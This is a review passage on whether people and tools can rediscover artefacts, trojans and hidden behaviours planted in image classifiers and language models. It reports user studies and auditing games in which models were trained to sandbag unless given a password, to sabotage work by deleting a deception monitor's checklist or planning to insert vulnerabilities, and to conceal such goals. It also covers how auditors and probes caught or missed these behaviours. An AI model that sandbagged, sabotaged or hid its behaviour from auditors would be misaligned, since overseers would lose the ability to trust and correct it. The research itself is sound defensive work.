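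To check that a model had learned its artefact, they added the artefact to images that the model had not assigned to the tied class and counted how many it then assigned to that class. They treated a model as reliant on the artefact if it reassigned more than 85% of these images. A clean control model had to stay below 10% for all three artefacts and every class.

The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible artefacts.

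Participants saw one of three types of explanation or only the classifier's answers. The first type was SmoothGrad heatmaps. The second was TCAV, which scores how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The third used influence functions to find the training images that most affected an answer. The median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation | Not told, clean model | Not told, planted model | Told, clean model | Told, planted model |
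|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation enabled participants to reject a planted model when they had no warning. With a warning, only those who saw TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the planted model one point lower than the clean one, with or without a warning. People without explanations never rated it lower. The warning made TCAV users rate both models more harshly, so it may have made them more willing to report a fault without improving their ability to detect one, which is what d′ measures. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to tell. The explanations seem to have raised some doubts, but these seldom led people to reject the model.

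TCAV depends on suspicion in another way, because it scores only the concepts that someone thinks to test. The researchers applied it to a model that estimated bone age from X-rays of hands and relied on a hospital's tag. The model's scores for anatomical concepts such as the wrist did not differ detectably from those of a clean model, so an engineer who never thought to test for tags would have seen nothing wrong.

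#### Heatmaps that mark an unused tag

The 2022 study also used computed comparisons to check for false alarms. The researchers drew an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, then measured how closely real heatmaps resembled it. Their similarity score is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for dog photographs that contained the tag:

| Heatmap method | Model that relies on the tag | Clean model |
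|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps were almost as close to the ideal when the model ignored the tag as when it relied on it. With the plain gradient method, they were slightly closer when the model ignored it. Part of the resemblance may come from blank areas, because the score compares whole pictures. The hand X-rays gave a clearer difference, for example 0.67 against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, but even there the clean model's heatmaps partly matched the tag.

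A user who sees the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that a sound model relies on it. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes an experiment with watermarks, argues more generally that explanations are driven by how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is about the task.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic than Adebayo and colleagues. It proposes a computed score for the same problem, and according to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown artefacts. Both could be right, because explanations of a model with a planted artefact might differ from those of a clean model in ways that software can measure but people don't notice.

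### Fifty pictures sorted by the model's output

People can also find a bias without an explanation method, by looking at what a model does with different inputs. Sixt and colleagues cite Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which users discovered favoured white people over people of colour. The researchers wanted to know whether modern explanations work better than inspecting a model's outputs in this way.

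The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from eight blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. In a narrow middle range of leg positions, either animal is equally likely. They planted a colour bias there, so that Stretchies tended to be red and Peekies blue. They also made the blocks rounder for clear Stretchies and squarer for clear Peekies. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

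Participants could learn this task within minutes, and nobody had prior knowledge of the animals. The researchers could also change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the trained classifier, which was 96.7% accurate. Changing the legs reversed its answer in 41.7% of pictures, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9% and background in 2.6%. The researchers therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. They treated shape and background differently despite their similar percentages because changes in shape tended to push the score in a consistent direction, while changes in background pushed it at random.

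Sixt and colleagues compared three displays, each with 50 pictures. The baseline was a grid of ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. It used only the model's inputs and outputs.

The second display showed counterfactuals, which are pictures altered to change the model's answer. The classifier first turned a picture x into a list of features z = φ(x), then computed the score

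f(x) = wᵀz + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers had chosen a network that also runs backwards, so they could move the features in the direction of w and convert the result into a new picture:

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

α sets the size of the step, and the score changes by exactly αwᵀw. A row of such pictures shows an animal gradually changing from one the model classifies as Peeky to one it classifies as Stretchy.

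The third display showed concepts that software had found in the network's activity using a method similar to ACE. Each concept had example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

A preliminary study with 50 people showed that the sorted grid left room for improvement. Of the 43 whose answers the researchers kept, 86% recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% recognised that colour did. In the main study, 240 people each saw one of the displays and judged whether each attribute was relevant. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people whom the researchers kept:

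| Attribute | Relevant to the model? | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted grid overall (p = 0.44). They helped people find the colour bias, but they also led more people to conclude wrongly that the model used the background. The software had slightly altered the background while changing the animal, and of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 took it as evidence that the background mattered. If colour counts as the artefact and background as the false alarm, d′ is about 1.7 for counterfactuals and 2.0 for the grid, so the extra errors cancelled the benefit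 of the extra discoveries.

The background did occasionally change the classifier's answer, so those participants had some reason to call it relevant. "Irrelevant" here means that the background had no consistent effect, a distinction that is hard to make when the only choices are "relevant" and "irrelevant".

Participants who saw the concept display did much worse than guessing. About 81% of them thought the background mattered, and fewer than half thought the legs did. Participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One complained that every picture had at least the whole animal highlighted, which gave no reason to single out the legs.

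The exclusions may have made the weaker displays look better than they were. Each group began with 80 people, and the researchers removed those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. They removed 9 from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If an explanation caused some of the misunderstanding, the results understate how much it confused people.

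*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment, which had 1,150 participants and included a husky-and-wolf classifier with a planted bias. One group trained with explanations, another without, and a third saw heatmaps of whatever was visually conspicuous in the picture, regardless of the model. The third group predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than the group without explanations.

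### Words planted in film reviews

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) ran a small study on text. They planted one of three artefacts in a set of film reviews, then trained a classifier on those reviews to tell positive from negative. The first artefact was six neutral adjectives inserted into positive reviews. The second was six common first names, which replaced the names in positive reviews. For the third, they kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

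Nine graduate students who had worked with similar models took part. Each did three tasks, with a different explanation method and artefact in each. A task showed ten reviews that the classifier had got wrong, and the student had to name the most probable artefacts and the sentiment each went with. Students could also type in their own text and see how the classifier responded.

Word highlighting marked the words in a review that most affected the model's answer. Training-example attribution retrieved the training reviews that had most influenced that answer. The combined method retrieved those reviews and highlighted the words that made them influential.

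| Explanation | Artefacts identified | Queries to the model | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples alone | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Word highlighting alone | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Combined method | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Showing students whole training reviews hardly helped them find the artefact. They had to work out for themselves what a long review had in common with the one in front of them, and most gave up early. Highlighting words in those reviews gave the best score, although students took about two minutes longer.

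With nine students, the difference between 32% and 47% could easily be due to chance. The researchers paired methods with artefacts at random, so one method may have had more of the easier artefacts. No group had only queries to work with. Students who used the combined method queried the classifier more than four times as often as those who saw only training examples. The explanation may have given them ideas to test, but some of their success probably came from the testing.

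An automated test on an artefact already in the data ranked the three methods in the same order. Some reviews include a rating such as "8/10", and reversing the rating changed the classifier's answer for about a third of those reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked whether a number was among the five words that each method ranked highest. It was for 98% of reviews with the combined method, 78% with word highlighting and none with training examples alone. The students scored far lower, even though their artefacts were also single words, so showing readers the right word is evidently not enough if they have no reason to pick it out from the rest.

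### What makes an artefact easier to find

Explanations worked best on artefacts that occupy a small, separate part of the input. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps for models that relied on the tag scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, compared with 0.13 to 0.35 for the background blur. A heatmap shows where something is, and blur is a property of a large area. Colour and shape in the animal pictures raise the same difficulty. They occupy the same pixels, so highlighting an animal can't show which of the two matters.

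Text has artefacts of this kind too. Some language models predict that one sentence follows from another only because they contain the same words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that highlighting words in a typical test example does not reveal this, because every word in the second sentence also appears in the first. The combined method can reveal it by highlighting only the shared words in training examples where some of the words differ.

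An explanation method can miss a small, visible mark if it divides the image badly. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the kind of segmentation that ACE uses, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur. A person looking through the segments would usually have had no "tag" concept to find.

The studies also differ in how much they told participants about what to look for. Sixt and colleagues asked about five named attributes, so participants only had to confirm or reject each one. Pezeshkpour and colleagues told students that artefacts were links between particular words and the sentiment of a review. Participants in the 2022 study who had no warning received neither kind of help. They were closest to the position of an engineer checking an unfamiliar model, and they never convincingly rejected a planted model. The 82% who found the colour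 bias with counterfactuals might not have thought of colour unprompted.

Whether people find a bias also depends on what they expect a bias to look like. Some participants in the animal study ruled out colour because they saw blue animals of both kinds. Most of those who expected a strict rule missed the colour bias, while those who thought in terms of tendencies coped better with exceptions. Most real artefacts are tendencies, so briefly explaining this before the task might improve scores as much as a better heatmap.

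Whether an explanation looks useful can depend on how strong the baseline is. The 2022 control group saw only the model's predictions and failed to distinguish models with a planted artefact from clean ones. The grid in the animal study also showed only inputs and outputs, but it had 50 pictures arranged by the model's certainty, and people who used it did about as well as those who saw counterfactuals. If Sixt and colleagues had compared counterfactuals only with concepts, the 52-point gap would have made counterfactuals look very effective.

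A sorted grid can expose an artefact only if the artefact sometimes appears without the thing it normally accompanies. Suppose every truck in the available photographs has a watermark and nothing else does. The grid would put all the watermarked trucks at one end, and people could not tell from it whether the model was responding to the truck or the watermark. Counterfactuals or heatmaps might separate the two, so explanations have the most to add in this case.

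### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies of biased models measure trust or agreement, either alongside discovery or instead of it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested different ways of charting how a biased model works. People who understood the charts better trusted the model less, largely because they perceived more bias. This fits the older finding that a good heatmap lowers ratings of a faulty model. The study also surveyed a control group who saw only a fair model.

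*DEXTER* (2025) explains image classifiers with generated pictures and text. In its user study, 100 Mechanical Turk workers judged how well the pictures matched the features the classifier attends to. The pictures for the class "dog sled" showed features that an existing dataset lists as spurious. But the workers were comparing explanations with evidence the researchers had supplied, so the study does not test whether the workers would have discovered the bias themselves.

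*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) examines the opposite risk, that extra material in an explanation might hide a bias. Three groups of 27 or 28 people saw explanations of a discriminatory model. One group saw a basic version, another also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and the third saw the fullest version. As the title indicates, the additions led people to give the model unjustified support. An accurate model can still discriminate, so accuracy statistics may reassure people without revealing the bias. The researchers also searched participants' written answers for signs that they noticed discrimination by race or gender, which is closer to an artefact test than a trust rating is.

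## Can people find a planted behaviour when no example of it is at hand?

Participants in the studies described so far mostly saw inputs that contained the artefact. An engineer checking an unfamiliar model may not have any such inputs. Suppose a classifier answers "cicada" whenever there is a fork in the picture, and none of her photographs shows a fork. The classifier will pass all her tests. Heatmaps won't help, because they only score parts of the pictures she already has, and a correct heatmap of a cicada photograph marks the cicada.

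To find the fork, she needs a tool that either constructs inputs the classifier labels "cicada" or searches a large collection for them. She then has to recognise a fork in the results.

### Twelve triggers in one classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether such tools help people. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and planted 12 trojans in it by altering a small share of its training photographs. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. There were three types of trigger:

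| Type | What sets off the wrong answer | Triggers | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in a texture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% |

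The researchers chose the planted wrong answers at random, so people could not guess them from general knowledge. A smiley made the classifier output "bullfrog", and elephant skin made it output "ice cream". After they planted these behaviours, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.9 percentage points lower.

For each patch or style trojan, the researchers altered one training photograph in 3,000. The patches covered about 8% of the picture and appeared in random places, with blurred edges so that the network wouldn't just learn to detect sharp borders. For natural features, they changed only the labels, for example relabelling photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada".

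Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph. The others worked only on photographs of a particular subject. The green star, for example, produced "orangutan" only on a picture of a wallet. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added the star to pictures of other things without changing their labels.

### Heatmaps compared with an edge detector

The researchers first applied heatmaps to photographs that contained the trigger, an advantage the engineer would not have. They tested 16 attribution methods on the four patch trojans without participants, using 100 photographs and two networks. They then correlated each heatmap's scores with a map that had 1 for every pixel in the patch and 0 elsewhere.

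Only one method, occlusion, consistently beat the baseline, which was an edge detector. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes. Five other methods, including LIME, were somewhat better than the edge detector on average.

The measure can score a correct heatmap a little too low. If the network recognises the smiley by its mouth, a correct heatmap might mark only the mouth and correlate poorly with a map of the whole patch. But an edge detector, whose output doesn't depend on what the network has learned, has the same handicap.

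### Working backwards from the answer

The main experiment compared nine methods that don't need a photograph of the trigger. Most of them start with a random picture and adjust it until the network gives the target answer. For a patch p and a target class t, the software looks for the p that minimises

average over x of L(f(x ⊕ p), t) + R(p)

Here x ⊕ p is a photograph x with the patch p pasted at a random position. L is small when the network f confidently outputs t, and R penalises noisy or otherwise unnatural patches. Averaging over many photographs and positions favours patches that work across all of them, as a real trigger would.

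Without the penalty, the result can be a pattern that works on the network but means nothing to a person. The methods differ mainly in how they avoid this:

- Adversarial patches adjust the pixels directly and penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
- TABOR, which its developers designed for triggers confined to one part of the picture, also penalises large patches. They had recovered triggers of a few pixels with it but had difficulty with larger ones.
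- Feature visualisation adjusts a whole picture to activate a chosen neuron. The researchers tried two ways of encoding the picture. For each, they tried both the output neuron for the target class and ten neurons from an earlier layer that had the most influence on it.
- Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator, a network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. One version adjusts the generator's internal activity to make a single patch. A new version retrains the generator so that it produces many different patches.
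- SNAFUE, also new, first makes synthetic patches with the generator. It then searches about 265,000 real pictures for those that cause similar activity in the network, and keeps the ten that most increase its confidence in the target class.

All of these methods can also show the target class itself instead of the planted trigger, because the easiest way to make a network output "cicada" is to show it a cicada. SNAFUE therefore discards any real picture that the network already classifies as a likely example of the target class.

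This rule may sometimes discard the trigger too. In a separate check, the researchers added the four actual patches to the collection, and SNAFUE's ten pictures included the right one in only two of the four cases. A patch that works on any photograph may also make the network give the target answer when shown alone, and SNAFUE would then discard it. The researchers don't say whether this happened.

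### A thousand people and eight options

For each method, Casper and colleagues showed 100 people ten pictures per trojan and asked which of eight options the pictures reminded them of. They ran nine such surveys and a tenth that combined the pictures from all the methods. Nobody took more than one survey. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

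Participants matched pictures, which they could do without knowing that there was a classifier or that someone had tampered with it. The experimenter already knew which class had a trojan, whereas an engineer with a suspect network would have to repeat the search for each of the 1,000 classes and decide which results looked odd.

With the best single method, people picked the right trigger 49% of the time on average, a score of 0.42 after correcting for guessing. SNAFUE and the two versions that use an image generator did best. Feature visualisation of the output neuron also did well with one of the two encodings. It largely failed with the other, and so did TABOR. Combining all the methods gave the highest average, but not by a statistically significant margin.

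Pictures of internal neurons were less useful than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues think this is because many neurons together recognise a trigger, while each is polysemantic, meaning it also responds to unrelated things. A person looking at ten such neurons sees many features and can't tell which one matters.

None of the methods worked for the four style triggers. If people were only guessing on those, an overall score of 49% would mean they got about 67% right on the other eight, so accuracy would differ greatly between types.

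How strongly the network had learned a trigger evidently did not determine whether people could find it. The elephant-skin trigger worked on every photograph and the fork trigger on fewer than a third, but a fork has a recognisable shape, while a texture such as elephant skin spreads over the whole picture and has no outline. Blurred backgrounds were similarly hard to detect with heatmaps in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

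The multiple-choice format may have made some methods look better than they were. When people have to choose, they may pick whichever option looks slightly more like the pictures, even if the pictures show nothing. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with TABOR on some style triggers, where its pictures were essentially noise that happened to resemble the right texture more than the alternatives. An eleventh survey, with pictures made from a clean copy of the network, would have shown how often people choose the "right" option when there is nothing to find.

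#### People and CLIP

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how well they match. CLIP compared the pictures with the eight options and divided its confidence among them. People did better than CLIP and were more consistent, and the researchers concluded that human trials were still the best standard.

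The scores are not fully comparable, because a person's score is the share of correct choices, while CLIP's is the average confidence it gave the right option. If CLIP always gave 30% to the right option and 10% to each of the other seven, it would choose correctly every time but score 30%. For most methods, CLIP also judged the ten pictures one by one, whereas people saw them together and could look for what they had in common. The difference in performance between CLIP and the participants may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores. CLIP is also an early model of its kind.

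#### Flaws that nobody planted

The researchers also used SNAFUE to search for natural flaws in an image classifier. They found, for example, that adding a cat to a photograph of a photocopier can make the network classify it as a printer, and that adding young children to a photograph of a tandem bicycle can make the network classify it as a tricycle. The researchers knew of nine earlier attacks of this type, which other people had designed partly by hand, and SNAFUE found working versions of all nine.

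But real flaws were often weak. In a search over 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, only about a fifth of the best pictures fooled the network at least half the time. For pairs of unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, one picture in 1,000 did.

It was also sometimes unclear what people should conclude from the pictures. One set that made the network confuse two breeds of dog included brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. An experimenter who had planted a trojan would know which of these caused the confusion, but this confusion was not planted, so someone would have to test each feature separately.

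### Naming a secret trigger

A competition the following year removed the multiple-choice options for part of the task. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges based on the same network. In one, entrants had to beat the 49% record on the 12 known trojans, with crowdworkers again choosing from eight options. Yun and colleagues set a new record by improving one of the generator methods.

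The entrants already knew those 12 triggers, so they could have adjusted their methods until the results looked right. The other challenge is stronger evidence. The network also contained four secret natural-feature trojans, and entrants had to name the triggers by any means they liked. There were five entries:

| Entry | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
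|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

The column headings give the wrong answer each trojan produced, with the trigger in brackets. Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which luck cannot explain because the trigger could have been almost any object.

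Some of the wrong guesses are informative. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag, so the tool may have correctly shown something the network associates with the target class, though an ordinary association rather than the planted one. Tagade and Rumbelow mention the same difficulty with their method, which tended to bring out the natural features of a class more strongly than the trojan.

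The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, extends TCAV so that a user can define a concept with a word instead of example images. Software converts the word into a direction v in the network's activity and measures how much the output for a class would rise if the activity moved that way. If g is the gradient of the class output, the comparison for each word is

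v · g(trojaned network) − v · g(clean network)

Ordinary associations mostly cancel out, because both networks have learned them. A word such as "carrot" should then rise to the top of the list for "drum". Yun and colleagues similarly looked for classes that the trojaned network confused but a clean one did not. But someone who trains a model from scratch and suspects a problem in the data may have no clean version to compare it with.

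The competition had no group without these tools. Carrots and chairs are common, so someone could also have run a large collection of photographs through the network and looked at everything it labelled "coho salmon". The chair trojan worked on about 18% of pictures with a chair, which might have been enough to reveal a pattern. This search would not have worked for the green star, because few collections contain pictures of wallets with green stars.

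Once again, nobody could identify the style triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that various methods can now help people find patch and natural-feature trojans, but that style triggers are either too hard for current methods to show or too hard for crowdworkers to recognise. This is partly because of how the tools were designed. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the method from Moore and colleagues was mainly for recovering patches and struggled with the other types, especially style.

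### Auditing a language model

People can ask a language model questions in any words they like, which they can't do with an image classifier. But the model may have learned to give answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and the number of possible questions is unlimited.

Researchers study this with auditing games, in which a red team plants a behaviour in a model and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The usual reference point is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), which describes a blind game on a model with a concealed goal. Later studies have used the format for other behaviours, and some have added harmless models to catch false alarms.

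*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) helps compare the two fields because its blue team audited both image classifiers and language models. In each of six rounds, the red team produced two models that performed about equally well on ordinary tasks. The blue team had to work out which one had the planted behaviour and what that behaviour was, sometimes with hints.

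In the first round, a small red triangle in the corner of a picture made a classifier answer "truck". The blue team compared the two models by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that would most increase the model's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the error, and ε sets the size of the change. The team identified the compromised model in 82% of cases by comparing how the two models performed on the altered pictures, and in every case when it looked only at trucks, as one hint suggested. But the altered pictures did not reveal the triangle. A method based on Integrated Gradients picked the right model in 11 of 15 pairs. Guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

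The language models needed different methods. One model had hidden instructions to tailor its answers using private details about the user. Without a hint, the blue team tricked it into writing out its supposedly private reasoning, which revealed the full instructions.

Another model had learned to promote the detergent brand Tide. When the blue team chatted with it about related subjects, it invented companies with Tide-themed names. Several attempts to find the behaviour inside the network failed, including one with crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that compares two models. The crosscoders' latents were too noisy to be useful.

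In a third case, the red team trained a model to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. Following a hint, the blue team asked both models for stories about a person with cancer, and the compromised one wrote happy endings more often. The blue team did not infer the planted behaviour from this. A happy ending is weak evidence of medical misinformation, since many harmless models write happy endings too.

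The rounds were few and informal, with no fixed time limit or standard way of scoring the descriptions, so they don't provide a success rate for any tool. In this study, however, people learned more about the language models from conversation than from the models' internal activity.

#### When the model hides what it can do

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. The red team trained models to underperform on certain tests unless the question included a password. The researchers could use the password to verify that the ability was still there, but the blue team didn't know the password, so it had no example of the model doing its best.

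The main game had five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The three or four people on that team had 160 person-hours to read answers, try prompts and examine internal activity.

They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas coin flips would have been right about half the time. They caught one of the two sandbagging models (a 50% hit rate) and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones (a 100% false-alarm rate).

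Reading the answers misled the blue team because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, which made those models' mistakes look genuine. The harmless models' habits, meanwhile, looked suspicious. The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also reacted to some of the harmless habits, and the team struggled to tell when to trust them.

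In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, which exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed. But the same training sometimes also improved harmless models, and the team ended with two of the five right.

The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The autoencoders showed some promise, but Taylor and colleagues caution that this is weak evidence that the blue team could have won with them. The blue team would have had to pick out the relevant latents from thousands of others without knowing which models were sandbagging.

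#### When the model doesn't hide

An audit at Anthropic had the opposite result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the models to conceal the sabotage. Two other models were harmless.

An automated agent first tested all five models in invented situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does this job in the company's real audits then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which random guessing would do about 3% of the time. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

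He succeeded by reading transcripts himself. The automated agent's overall report identified only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the evidence against the other two. When he opened the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour, he found clear cases. One model had to repair a program that monitors other models for deception, and its repair deleted the list of things to look for. Another wrote in its private reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage.

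After the game, the researchers found more evidence with a technique from Marks and colleagues, in which the model continues a text in a voice other than the assistant's. When they gave one saboteur the opening "The next time I'm deployed," it described a plan to insert vulnerabilities. The auditor had missed this evidence during the game but didn't need it.

The two audits involved different behaviours, models and teams, so they are not direct opposites. The most obvious difference is still how well the behaviour was concealed. A saboteur that deletes a safety check leaves evidence in a single transcript, but one wrong answer from a sandbagging model looks like any other wrong answer. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtler sabotage to be much harder to catch. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) supports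 them, although its flaws were planted in experiments and not in a model. The 25 auditors recruited for the study had help from AI systems but did not distinguish sabotaged work from honest work significantly better than chance.

### What counts as finding it, and what did the work?

"Finding" the behaviour means something different in almost all of these studies. Participants in the 2023 surveys matched pictures to a list, while competition entrants had to name the trigger. The blue team in the sandbagging game had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests, but did not have to find the password.

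A team can therefore succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. In the red triangle round, the team could pick out the compromised classifier every time without learning what triggered it. They could then reject the model, but they couldn't warn users which pictures to avoid. In the surveys, by contrast, a participant could match the pictures to a fork without knowing that a classifier was at fault.

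The studies also differ in whether false alarms were possible. The image surveys had no clean network, so nobody could report a trigger where there was none. False alarms can matter a lot, since the team's main problem in the sandbagging game was suspecting harmless models.

In the image surveys, participants had only an explanation to go on, so any score above chance came from the pictures or from the way the options were chosen. The language-model audits let people use any method they liked, and successful audits relied mostly on prompting the model, reading its output or training it further. The probes in the sandbagging game gave the strongest evidence that examining a model's internals can help, but even they produced false alarms.

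None of these audits randomly assigned some teams to work with explanations of internal activity and others to work without them, so the results don't show that such explanations are useless for language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, scoring a tool by how much better an auditor does with it than without it. It also warns that an improvement on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

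The group without the tool must still be able to prompt the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues point out that a tool for examining a model's internals may seem to work only because using it involves prompting the model, and the model's answers reveal the behaviour. They trained more than 720 models to make decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one.

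The auditors in this experiment were AI systems that had to predict the model's decisions on new cases. On models that gave no explanation or a false one, methods based on gradients beat a baseline that used only inputs and outputs, while other methods of examining the internals performed poorly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that an automated auditor did best with tools that relied only on questioning the model, even though the models did not disclose their planted behaviours when asked directly. So far, examining a model's internals has helped most clearly when the model's own explanation is missing or false.

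## What does finding or missing the artefact say about the explanation?

A participant finds an artefact only if the model relies on it, the explanation shows it, and she notices and reports it. If she misses it, any of these conditions may have failed, and her score doesn't show which.

Suppose the experimenter has confirmed that the model relies on the artefact. Let s be how often the explanation shows the artefact, n how often participants notice and report it when the explanation shows it, and g how often they get the right answer by guessing. Then

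P(correct answer) = s·n + (1 − s·n)·g

The product s·n is the share of answers that come from seeing the artefact in the explanation. Everyone else has to guess.

With eight options, g is 1/8. Suppose one tool's pictures contain the trigger 90% of the time, but are so cluttered that only half of the participants notice it (s = 0.9, n = 0.5). A second tool's pictures contain the trigger only half of the time, but 90% of participants notice it when it is there (s = 0.5, n = 0.9). The product of s and n is 0.45 for both tools, so both score about 0.52, even though the first shows the trigger far more reliably. If everyone noticed the trigger when the second tool showed it, that tool would score higher, at about 0.56.

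A good score does set a lower limit on s. Rearranging the formula gives

s·n = (P − g) / (1 − g)

which is the same correction for guessing as in the intruder test. Since n can't exceed 1, s must be at least as large as the product. The best single tool in the 12-trojan survey scored 49%, or 0.42 after the correction, so its pictures must have shown the trigger at least 42% of the time. A score at chance sets no such limit. The tool may never have shown the trigger, or it may have shown it every time to people who didn't recognise it.

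This calculation depends on g, which is 1/8 only if people who notice nothing choose evenly among the options. When participants answer in their own words, g depends on how obvious the artefact is. In the husky study, the number of participants who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25 out of 27. Taking 12/27 as the guessing rate gives a product of 0.87. For a watermark that nobody would guess, the same 25 answers would give 0.93.

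### Separating the explanation from the reader

Experimenters can measure s without participants, because they know what the explanation should show. Casper and colleagues did something similar when they compared heatmaps with the location of the planted patch. A high s is evidence of correctness only if the explanation marks the artefact less often in a clean model, and some heatmaps did not.

Experimenters can estimate n by showing people an explanation known to be accurate. In the bail study, the summaries reproduced the hand-written rules exactly, so s was 1. Since 70% of readers described the bias correctly, n was about 0.7 if few could have guessed the details.

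Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar loss when AI agents were the investigators, and called it the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. With another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, latents about governance and regulation helped. Agents identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it.

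One tool let agents give the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, but they did not use it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A low success rate in those runs is therefore weak evidence about what the tool could have shown.

### When the experimenter sets the correctness

If n stayed the same for every explanation, a more correct explanation would always score higher. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between correctness and understanding directly by controlling how correct the explanations were. It used forward simulation, in which people predict a model's answers, rather than artefact rediscovery.

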